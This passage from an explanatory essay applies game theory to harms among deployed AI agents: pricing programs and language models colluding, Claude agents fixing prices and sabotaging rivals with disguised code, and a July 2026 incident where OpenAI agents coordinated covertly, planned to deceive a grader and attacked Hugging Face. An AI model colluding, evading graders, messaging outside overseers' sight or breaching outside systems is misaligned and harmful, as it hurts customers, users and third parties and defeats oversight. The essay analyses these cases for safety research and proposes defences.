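| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust colluding | Top third | Top third |

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, "always cooperate" would count as colluding, because it does well with a cooperative partner and badly against one that always defects. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, would count as robust colluding, because the best response to it is to cooperate.

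The programs also keep learning after deployment. In Q-learning, a program stores an estimate of future profit for every price in every situation. After each round it moves one estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed, and the learning rate sets how far. A rate of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway, while a rate of 0.005 barely changes it. Luo and colleagues call a category combined with a learning rate a meta-strategy. Three rates for each category, plus a fast-learning program with random initial estimates, gave them ten meta-strategies.

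The payoffs between these meta-strategies form a meta-game, an empirical game where each choice is a whole policy or learning algorithm instead of a single price. To fill in the payoff table, Luo and colleagues drew one policy for each meta-strategy, played every pair from 100 random starting points, and repeated this with 40 sets of policies. They redrew whenever a policy would have met itself or its training partner, so any collusion had to arise between different policies that had not trained together.

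They also drew best-response graphs, which show how well meta-strategies do against each other. A meta-strategy's score against an opponent is its payoff divided by the highest payoff any meta-strategy earns against that opponent. In the original two-price game, Low earns 3 against High, and High earns 4 against itself, so Low's score against High is 0.75. The weight of the arrow between two meta-strategies is the sum of the scores over all the sampled games.

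### When collusion survives the choice

Luo and colleagues found equilibria for three combinations of costs. In the table, "fast" means a learning rate of 0.5 and "slow" means 0.005.

| Sellers' costs | Pure equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Colluding, fast | About half colluding, fast; the rest robust colluding | About 70% in the pure equilibrium and 50% in the mixed one |
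| Both 0.8 | Less colluding, slow | Mostly robust colluding or less colluding, slow | Lower |
| 1 and 0.8 | None reported | High-cost seller: mostly robust colluding, slow. Low-cost seller: less colluding, mostly slow | Does not last |

When sellers have equal costs of 1, a seller can therefore choose a colluding program purely out of self-interest. The best-response graph suggests that colluding policies that are easy to exploit need to learn fast so they can adapt when a rival undercuts them, while robust ones do better when they learn slowly and keep the behaviour that made them robust. The program with random initial estimates reached an index of about 65% against a copy of itself, but most of the trained programs exploited it, so it was not part of the equilibrium. It would have looked like a serious risk in an experiment that only paired programs with copies of themselves.

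Luo and colleagues found no evidence that their trained pairs relied on credible threats, meaning punishments that would be in the punisher's interest to carry out. An analyst who searched only for cartels sustained by such threats would have missed these pairs.

Lower costs weaken collusion because they increase the reward for undercutting. Suppose two shops both charge 8, and ten customers each buy one item from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. A shop with a cost of 5 per item earns 5 × 3 = 15, and would earn 10 × 2 = 20 by charging 7. A shop with a cost of 4 earns 5 × 4 = 20, and would earn 10 × 3 = 30 by charging 7. Undercutting raises the low-cost shop's profit by 10 and the high-cost shop's by 5.

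If undercutting led both shops to charge 7 from then on, each would lose 5 per day compared with the agreed price. The high-cost shop would keep to the agreement if its discount factor were at least 1/2, but the low-cost shop would need one of at least 2/3. In Luo and colleagues' market, the low-cost seller accordingly chose competitive policies. The high-cost seller responded with robust policies, which protect it from exploitation while still allowing some collusion.

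Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% even when one seller's cost was twice the other's, with both programs using the same settings. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to letting each seller choose its own settings. Their programs also interacted for far fewer rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Their analysis also assumes that each seller knows the other's cost, and a seller that had to guess might choose differently.

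### How one new strategy can change the answer

The 70% equilibrium might not survive if new policies were added to the table. It consists of policies from the colluding category, which by definition do badly against an opponent tailored to exploit them. The table contains no such opponent, because every policy in it came from ordinary training or random initial estimates. PSRO would train one and add it. Luo and colleagues did not do this, but two of their other tests show how much adding a policy can matter.

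One test included additional programs that started with lower estimates of future profit, as a seller might if it expected its rival to compete. The pure equilibria of this larger table used robust colluding policies with the lower estimates. The colluding, fast-learning program with the original estimates was no longer in equilibrium, and collusion fell. That program would still have ranked first by average payoff against all the strategies in the table, even though it did badly against the equilibrium strategies.

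The other test used the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which picks the price with the highest sum of average profit so far and a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. UCB programs colluded more with each other than Q-learning programs did. But when Luo and colleagues added the Q-learning program with random initial estimates, it became part of both the pure and the mixed equilibrium, even though it had been too weak to be in the equilibrium when the table contained only Q-learning programs. A search limited to UCB programs would therefore have overstated how well their collusion withstands competition from other software.

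Shorter contests also moved the equilibrium towards robust policies. In a contest of 3,000 rounds, or about a month, a program has less time to recover from being exploited, so its initial policy matters more.

### Language models as sellers

Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two OpenAI models from 2025. Each of the 24 possible strategies combined a model, a prompt and a record of earlier play. GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so they searched six strategies for GPT-5 mini, with four prices and 50 rounds.

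Two of the six were pure equilibria, and the sellers' profits in both were close to those under full collusion. One strategy had a record of play against tit-for-tat and a prompt suggesting that the seller predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a record of play against a robust colluding Q-learning policy and no strategic advice. With neither advice nor a record, GPT-5 mini priced competitively unless the game began at collusive prices. An earlier experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues had found collusion with a similar prompt and no record, but it used models that are no longer available.

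The collusion thus developed from experience that the researchers supplied. It could still cause harm outside the experiment, because an agent in a real market could also start with a record of past prices, and a record of high prices might have the same effect. The strategy trained against tit-for-tat could also restore high prices after a long period of competition, because it kept trying a collusive price until some rivals followed. This kind of collusion might therefore return after a regulator broke it up.

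### Coded strategies in groups of up to 256

Luo and colleagues studied two sellers at a time, while Willis and colleagues studied groups of 4 to 256 agents. Groups this large were feasible because a language model wrote each strategy once, as a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies under Collective instructions, which put the group's welfare first, and Selfish instructions, which put the agent's own payoff first. The model described each strategy in words and then turned the description into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies for every combination of instruction and game, for a total of 9,216 across the three models.

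The three games each last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and all the players share the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes one unit. If at least half of the group contributes, a disaster is avoided and everyone receives 2.
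- In the common pool game, each player takes a small or a large amount from a stock that regrows. The stock stays full if everyone takes the small amount. It falls to 62.5% after a round in which half of the players take the large amount, and it disappears permanently if they all do.

Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in every proportion and measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100% (the highest). The conditions that produced low welfare differed between models. In the public goods game, welfare stayed fairly high for Gemini even when every strategy was Selfish, but fell almost to 0% for GPT when most strategies were Selfish. In the common pool game, Gemini's welfare was high in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 it reached only about 50% even when every strategy was Collective.

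A payoff table comparing instructions would not explain that last failure, since all the agents had received the instruction meant to protect the group. The failure came from the strategies the model wrote, and it appeared only when those strategies ran in a large group.

### Imitation among 512 users

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. In every generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64, and each user compared payoffs with one other random user. If the other user's payoff was higher by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user copied that choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0.1 gave a 52.5% chance of copying, and the largest possible gap gave 73%. Users also occasionally changed model or instruction at random. This process resembles replicator dynamics with chance added.

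After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled around these averages:

| Game | Groups of 4: Collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The Selfish instruction spread in the larger groups, and welfare collapsed in all three games. Collective users have a better chance of meeting only one another in small groups. If half of the users are Collective, about 1 in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, but a group of 64 almost never does. Larger groups still did worse when Willis and colleagues varied how strongly users responded to payoffs and how many games they played per generation. The imitation experiment used only groups of 4 and 64, so it does not cover groups of 256.

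Part of this effect comes from the rules of the games. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 in a group of n gets back 2/n from its own contribution, so it loses 0.50 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The incentive to be selfish therefore nearly doubles, even if the models behave the same way.

Willis and colleagues call the resting points of this process equilibria, but they did not test whether a user could gain by switching alone. Such a test would be easy, since a user has only six choices of model and instruction. In the collective risk game, an equilibrium search over actions would also have found an equilibrium that the imitation process missed, a round in which exactly half of the group contributes. A contributor who stopped would earn 1 instead of 2, and a player who keeps its unit would earn 2 instead of 3 by contributing. This equilibrium gives the highest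 possible welfare. A round in which nobody contributes is also an equilibrium, and in a group of 64 its welfare score is about 24%. The population scored 23%, which suggests that imitation led it close to this worse equilibrium instead of the better one.

Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as "structural rather than predictive". It identifies where imitation tends to lead but not how long a real population would take to get there. The model also leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any communication between agents.

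An earlier experiment with pairs of players had a less gloomy result. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had two older models write strategies for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned an average of 3.00 per round against one another, while its aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against them. Against an aggressive strategy, cooperative ones earned 1.55 and aggressive ones 1.81. If players can choose only between these two types, the averages form a stag hunt like the two-price game, with a good pure equilibrium where both cooperate and a bad one where both are aggressive. Cooperation is the better choice unless more than about 78% of opponents are aggressive. A player in a pair can punish a defector directly, which is impossible in a large anonymous group.

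### Price agreements and turf wars among Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. The experiment did not search for equilibria. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

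The explicit agreements leave little doubt that the agents were trying to collude. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fully. Whether the prices are evidence of collusion depends on how high they were. Anthropic gives no figures for this, but the collusion index would measure it.

A deviation test would then show whether the collusion could last. The analyst would replace one agent with a program that charges a cent less than the others, let the remaining agents react, and compare the program's profit with the replaced agent's. If the program earned more even after the others reacted, the high prices would depend on the agents' habits, and any seller could profit by switching programs. If it did not, the market would have passed one test for a harmful equilibrium, although other deviations might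 still be profitable.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and classified each ending as force, withdrawal, truce or no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

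The incompatible instructions made some conflict unavoidable, but they did not determine the agents' tactics. An analyst who listed the strategies beforehand might well have left out disguised code. Mythos 5 agents sometimes ended the conflict in another unexpected way, by agreeing to a performance contest between the three languages. The losers then abandoned their users' tasks, so even this peaceful outcome was harmful if harm includes failing the user.

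### Changing one rule at a time

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the agents and the task fixed and changed a single rule. Three agents have 12 units of resources between them and choose how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reaches a target within three rounds, play ends and the agents still in the game survive. If it falls short, the rule decides who is eliminated. Elimination stands in for penalties such as shutting an agent down. One of the five rules eliminates nobody until the last round and then eliminates everyone. The other four each eliminate one agent: a random one, one chosen by vote, the poorest, or the richest. Chen tested seven models on 228 combinations of resources and targets, in 33,924 games overall.

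Changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the deadliest for four other models. When the rule targeted the poorest agent, that agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games.

The study compares the models with a program that, under each rule, plays the equilibrium with the most survivors, except for a 10% chance of a random contribution at each decision. Under the rule that targets the poorest, all seven models lost more agents than this program did, by 11 to 67 percentage points. Chen interprets the gap to mean that the models selected an unsafe equilibrium when a safer one was available. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it never tests whether an agent could have gained by contributing a different amount. Some of the losses may have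 resulted from mistakes that a better model might avoid under the same rule.

Chen also tested GPT-5.1 in a one-round version, with and without the sentence identifying who would bear the loss. The poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games with the sentence and 22% without it, although the payoffs were the same. Chen concludes that identifying the poorest agent as the one who would bear the loss caused the others to target it. But an agent that doesn't know who will be eliminated has a selfish reason to contribute more, because it might be the one eliminated. Solving the game with and without that information would show how much of the drop ordinary incentives can explain. Over three rounds, the rate without the sentence rose to 65% as agents worked out the rule from who had been eliminated.

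Like GT-HarmBench, this experiment measures how particular models play games that a researcher designed. It has only three agents, which cannot communicate, and Chen warns that newer versions of the models may behave differently.

### Harms that nobody built in

These studies show that harmful equilibria can be found among programs and language models, at least in small empirical games. They give much weaker evidence that a search can find a harm nobody suspected. Luo and colleagues sorted policies by how collusive they were before looking for equilibria, and Willis and colleagues chose games known for setting individual interest against the common good. The 2003 tournament is the best example of a harm the designers did not intend, since they later treated the suppliers' pricing rule as a flaw. However, people noticed that harm before any search found it.

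Most of the surprises came from running the agents. Gemini's Collective strategies depleted the common pool in large groups. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. That outcome is obvious without an equilibrium search, but the system's operator could use a search to find out whether asking the agents to send fewer requests would be enough, or whether each agent would still gain by sending more.

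Each approach can therefore supply what the other lacks. An analyst could turn the tactics from Anthropic's turf war into a list of strategies, such as fighting, withdrawing, offering a truce, and accepting a truce only to resume the attack later. Each agent's payoff would depend on whether it finished its task, and the analyst would score the damage separately. Replacing one Mythos 5 agent with an Opus 4.6 agent that keeps fighting would be a useful first test. The 98% truce rate comes from copies of a single model, so it does not show whether a truce would survive an opponent that gains by breaking it.

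## Whether equilibrium analysis fits deployed agents

A harmful equilibrium in a simulator is a reason to expect harm after deployment only if four premises hold:

1. The simulated payoffs match the incentives that the agents will face.
2. The list of strategies contains what the agents will do.
3. The agents, or the people who choose them, move towards equilibria.
4. The harm lasts long enough to be part of an equilibrium.

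Pricing programs come close to meeting all four conditions. A shop's profit is a number both the analyst and the owner can see, the possible actions are prices, the owner has a reason to replace a program that earns less, and the market opens again every day. Language-model agents that use tools and talk to one another are a harder case.

### Payoffs, and what agents believe about them

The first premise is easiest to defend where the rules are explicit. For example, an analyst can run an auction's own code and measure each bidder's profit in dollars. The payoff estimates also don't always have to be exact. At High/High in the two-price game, an agent that undercuts earns 1 less than it would by staying at High, so the profile is still an equilibrium under the estimated payoffs as long as each is within 0.5 of the true one.

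An agent acts on the payoffs it expects, which may differ from those in the payoff table. If the agent misunderstands the rules, even a table built from a perfect simulation of them will not match the incentives it acts on. Training and prompts can also give an agent aims that the table leaves out.

An analyst can partly address this problem by solving the same game with several payoff tables. One table would be based on the true rules, another on the rules as an agent would understand them from documents it can read, and others on different guesses about the agent's aims. If the simulator saved the outcome of each run, the analyst can rescore the old runs instead of running the simulator again. A harmful equilibrium that appears with most of the tables deserves more attention than one that depends on a particular guess.

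### Strategies nobody listed

The best way to satisfy the second premise is to use the deployed agents themselves as the strategies in the table, counting each combination of model and prompt as one strategy. Each strategy then includes everything the agent does in the simulator, even moves the analyst didn't anticipate.

Simulated agents can only do what the simulator allows, and some behaviour appears only in long runs or large groups. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would discover a hidden way to communicate. A simulation with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while one with 30,000 agents has about a 95% chance. The analyst can run larger and more realistic simulations, but one that is realistic enough to reveal a dangerous action may also allow that action to cause real harm.

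### Whether language models play equilibria

The third premise is doubtful for individual language models. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents based on Google's Gemini Pro in a bidding game and a game in which firms choose how much to produce. In a two-agent version of the bidding game, the agents bid for shares of a resource, and the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its share of the total bids.

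In the one-round equilibrium both agents bid 0.5, so each gets half of the resource, worth 1, and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. These lower bids are not an equilibrium of a single round, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could bid about 0.35 and earn about 1.21.

The prompt largely determined what the agents did. Agents instructed to maximise only their payoff in the current round converged to the equilibrium. Those instructed to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. In a third prompt, agents were told that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, two agents settled close to the highest total payoff. Larger groups did so only if the agents could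 see one another's bids and not just the total.

This is weaker evidence against equilibrium analysis than it may seem. The third prompt supplied a strategy much like the cartel's rule in the repeated pricing game, and such rules can form an equilibrium when the game is repeated. They can also harm outsiders. When the bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the resource's seller collects 0.2 instead of 1.

Yao and colleagues model the agents' choices with an adjusted payoff, which adds the other agents' estimated payoffs, multiplied by a weight θ, and subtracts a penalty for acting differently from the others. They infer that θ falls as the last round approaches and drops to almost zero after another agent stops cooperating. Such a weight can change the equilibria of a game. In the version of the two-price game where undercutting earns 5, an agent with weight θ scores 4 + 4θ for pricing High against High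 and 5 for undercutting. High/High is therefore an equilibrium once θ reaches 1/4, whereas Low/Low is the only equilibrium if agents count only their own profits. Yao and colleagues drew the rules for θ from the agents' written reasoning and from the same experiments the rules are meant to explain, so the rules still need testing on new games.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found the more basic problem that some models hardly respond to incentives. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium for any p below 100%. Reaching the target can be an equilibrium only if p is at least 50%.

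The study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where contributing only loses money. Several could identify which of two plans paid more at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, which put the target out of reach, no model played the best response, which was to contribute nothing.

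The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach its target and hinted twice at an equal split. Neutral wording made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues chose models that developers might run in large numbers, so the most capable models may adapt better.

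An equilibrium search would overstate the risk of disaster with these models. At a risk of 30%, it would predict no contributions and a 30% chance of disaster, whereas most of the models contributed about enough to prevent it. But in mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail.

### Selection among models and prompts

A population of agents can move towards an equilibrium even if no agent calculates best responses. If users abandon models and prompts that earn less, as the imitating users did in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, the ones that remain may end up at an equilibrium without any agent adapting. Whether the population is at an equilibrium then depends on whether a user would gain by switching to another model or prompt, rather than on whether an agent would gain by choosing another action.

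Huynh and colleagues tested this reply by treating each model as a strategy in an empirical game and measuring payoffs in mixed groups. In their selection process, agents tend to copy models that earn more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

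Population size affects which agents others copy. Suppose the risk is 90% and five agents contribute 20 units each, while the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target by 2 units. The sixth agent expects to keep 10% of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, while the others expect to keep 2.0 each. If this group is the whole population, the agent that caused the failure earns the most, so the others copy it. In a larger population, agents in successful groups keep 20 units each, which makes them far more attractive to copy.

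Selection can therefore justify the third premise, but only if the analyst knows whom users compare themselves with. It may also be too slow to explain harm that develops within a few days of deployment.

### Harm that happens once

The fourth premise suits cartels and bad conventions. If any agent would lose by being the only one to leave the equilibrium, the harm can continue until someone changes the rules. But other serious harms need to happen only once. If agents steal a database, the data remains stolen even if they stop the next day. Providers may also replace a model before its behaviour has settled.

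An analyst can include time in the strategies. In a stopping game, each player decides when, if ever, to take an irreversible step. The equilibrium is then a complete course of events, which can include a single day of harm followed by calm.

### The incident of July 2026

A real incident tests all four premises. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a benchmark, ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

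Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites the benchmark creators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. On 8 July an agent assigned one of these impossible tasks used a shared internal service to ask other agents for help. Others found the request and replied, and the service became a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

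Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read in ExploitGym's published description that a grader checks whether the agent used the intended weakness. They expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader or alter the evidence. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

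OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the test checked only the flag, so the grader the agents feared did not exist and the attack did not improve their scores. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had previously solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents mentioned on the board.

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) gives a more exact count, based on the investigators' data on each agent. The data cover 1,206 agents and record the start of an attack for 684 of them. The investigators' own total is 688, and the published data do not explain the difference.

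From the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July, about 22% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. The first working Hugging Face credentials didn't appear on the board until the morning of 10 July, so the early count evidently includes agents that were still looking for a way in. On 11 July participation rose to about 92%. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at almost the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down.

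The investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, to read the transcripts. They caught several errors in its readings and warn that they probably missed others, so the overall counts are more reliable than any single account of an agent's reasons.

### The decision to attack

Graber models the agents that joined the attack as a mean-field game. Every agent on the board already has a flag and must decide when, if ever, to attack. It cannot take the decision back.

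Let π be the agent's estimate of the probability that the grader checks how it got the flag. A passing score is worth 1, so an agent that never attacks expects 1 − π. An attacker has some chance per hour, ψ, of finding a way to make its flag pass, and some chance per hour, η, of being caught and scoring 0. It may also value helping the others, which adds a term that grows with the number of agents on the board, M. The attack is worthwhile at a given moment if

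π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η

Here ε is the weight the agent gives to the group's benefit, and a is how quickly attackers find a method that works for everyone. The left side contains π because a fix is useful only if the grader checks. The right side contains 1 − π because an agent that would have failed anyway loses nothing by getting caught.

Rearranging this condition at the time when the board is fullest gives the belief threshold:

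π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM)

Graber proves that if π is at or below this value, nobody attacks in any equilibrium. If an attacker has a 1% chance per hour of finding a fix and a 1% chance of being caught, and gives no weight to the group, the threshold is 1/2. If a discovery raises the chance of a fix to 10% per hour, the threshold falls to 1/11, and an agent that thinks the check is only 10% likely now has a reason to attack.

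The same reasoning explains which agents came to the board. An agent with an impossible task expects 0 by working alone and 1 − π by taking a flag from the board. If π is 0.7, it gains 0.3. If an agent that could solve its task honestly took a flag, its expected payoff would fall from 1 to 0.3, because it believes that the flag's first appearance in its transcript would count against it.

### A crowd without a stampede

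In Graber's first model, an agent has more reason to wait and let others take the risk when there are more attackers, because somebody is more likely to soon find a method that works for everyone. A jump in participation from 22% to 92% looks like a bank run, but in a bank run each withdrawal gives other customers a stronger reason to withdraw.

Graber instead explains the jump by a series of public discoveries, each of which made attacking look more promising to agents with different beliefs. In the version that best matches the participation curve, the agents don't influence one another. ψ starts at 0.01% per hour and doubles with each of six discoveries, while η stays at 0.1%. The agents' beliefs follow a skewed distribution with a median of 0.37. The table shows what these settings imply.

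| Latest discovery | Threshold | Agents whose belief exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.91 | 19% |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 10 July, 11:55 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 11 July, 04:40 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 11 July, 08:20 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 11 July, 11:10 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 11 July, 16:00 | 0.14 | 85% |

The full calculation also assumes that agents may expect further discoveries. It gives a steady 21% before the jump and 83% after it, compared with the real figures of 22% and 92%. Its error is about half that of a simple S-shaped curve fitted to the same data.

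The agents still influenced one another. They learned of the discoveries through the board, and some attacked because another agent told them to. The investigators found that, of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were carrying out an assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused over whether it was allowed to attack, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A direct test of whether assignments led agents to attack would compare agents that received them with similar agents that did not, but the published data don't record which agents received one.

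### Where the models failed

The first model gave every agent the same belief. Graber solved it with 3,454 combinations of settings, and none produced the long period in which a steady minority attacked. The best combination predicted 309 new attackers in the busiest hour, when there were 100, and fitted the participation curve less well than the plain S-curve did. The model also predicted that most agents that arrived late with plenty of time left would stay out, but most joined.

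Graber then let the attackers make the discoveries, at a rate proportional to their number. In most of the solutions, the discovery came a median of 11 hours after the jump it was supposed to cause. With a gradual build-up of discoveries, the median delay was 20 hours. If only attackers search, nobody is searching before the attack begins, so a future discovery cannot start it. An agent that expects others to make a discovery also does better to wait for it.

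The real discoveries came from a few agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent made two of the decisive discoveries, the first while doing a task another agent had posted. While it was active, a leading coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. A rate that depends on the number of agents cannot represent such organised work by a small group.

In the later versions, Graber therefore takes the times of the six discoveries from the data. These versions describe how several hundred agents responded but cannot predict when the discoveries would come, so getting the hour of the jump right is only weak evidence for them. Graber suggests that a complete model would combine a few influential players with a large population that reacts to them.

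Even the best version misses one of the six features that Graber set out to match, because too few of its agents attack at the end. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so the distribution of beliefs is a guess that happens to fit. It implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of the check and that between a tenth and a fifth did not believe in it. A researcher with the transcripts could test this by looking for both groups.

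### Whether a search could have found it

A search that used the true payoffs would have found no danger. Since the grader accepted any correct flag, an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated, and attacking would only have added risk. The incentive to attack came from the agents' beliefs, and an analyst could have found it by solving the game again with the rules in the published description.

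A list of ordinary strategies for solving ExploitGym tasks would not have included creating a message board. PSRO might not have added it either, because a message that nobody reads doesn't improve an agent's payoff. An agent that prices High alone faces the same problem. But OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file for its own later use and others noticed it. Such a note can help the agent that left it even if no other agent reads it, so a search that used the real agents in a faithful copy of the system could have arrived at the message board step by step.

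The board was also one of several channels that agents used to exchange messages. Agents had used the same service for this during training in May, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of the activity late that month. On 8 July, some agents were already using a different channel before the main board appeared. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know about the board, and their repairs erased it, but the agents built new ones within days. A full-scale rehearsal would therefore probably have produced a board, and an analyst who knew about the events in May could have added one to the simulator.

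The attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict. It depended on flaws that nobody had listed, and a rehearsal without internet access would have left out the target. An analyst could have included a general strategy of breaking into outside systems for information, assumed a chance of success, and calculated how high that chance had to be before agents would try it. The analyst could then have warned about this type of behaviour, but not predicted its target or date. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a surprise. The evaluation was itself supposed to be a contained test, so a realistic rehearsal could have caused the same harm.

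The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Some agents weighed costs and benefits much as a game theorist would. One concluded that its own chances were already near zero and agreed to end its run early to gather information for the others. But OpenAI quotes other agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical. Four days was too short for selection among users to have an effect, although training may have had a similar effect earlier. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more common, and the rewards reinforced them.

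The fourth premise remains untested because the shutdown on 12 July came less than a day after participation passed 50%. The attack had already damaged Hugging Face, but nobody knows whether it would have continued or whether the agents would have lost interest, as the coordinator with the many assignments had.

### Changing the game or the agents

Graber argues that developers should change the rules and setting of the interaction because they cannot be sure of the goals of every agent in a large population. Three ways to do so follow from the inequality for the decision to attack.

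The developer could convince the agents that the grader never checks how they got the flag. With π at zero, no agent attacks, but the evaluation can no longer detect cheating.

It could make the evidence impossible to alter, for example by keeping logs where no agent can reach them. This makes both ψ and a zero, and no agent attacks at any belief short of certainty, provided there is some risk of being caught. Graber prefers this option but admits that the result is almost true by definition, since the model gives agents no other reason to attack.

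Or it could raise η, the agents' perceived risk of being caught, by planting decoy passwords that trigger an alarm when anyone uses them. The risk needed to deter an agent depends on its beliefs. After the sixth discovery in the table, it is 0.64% per hour for an agent with π = 0.5 and nearly 6% for one with π = 0.9. Deterrence also weakens if agents watch one another attack for days without consequences. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, but most of the attack was already over.

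The incident suggests that secure logs would not have been enough. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no agent had erased evidence from its past transcript by 13 July, yet hundreds attacked, hoping to find a way around the grader. In the inequality, ψ must therefore be the agent's perceived chance of success, so a developer must both protect the evidence and convince agents that it is out of reach. Agents may also attack for reasons outside the model. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 89 wanted a solution to their task or a private dataset of earlier attempts, and secure logs don't make those less useful to an agent that has not yet seen its flag.

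Graber also cites a proof, based on the theory of incomplete contracts, that changing the rules alone always leaves some loss of welfare. The reply is that the theorems about attacks show only that an attack is not an equilibrium under certain conditions, not that the remaining outcome is the best possible.

Other evidence favours changing the agents as well. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and software of the public ChatGPT. This change leaves the tasks and the grader as they were. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

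Another of its remedies changes both the payoffs and the agents. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model in training for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely. Suppose reporting a task as impossible earns r, while an honest solution still earns 1. An agent that can solve its task prefers to solve it as long as r is below 1. An agent with an impossible task prefers the report to a flag from the board once r exceeds 1 − π, which is 0.3 if it thinks the check is 70% likely. If it also expects an attack to succeed, r has to be higher for it to prefer the report.
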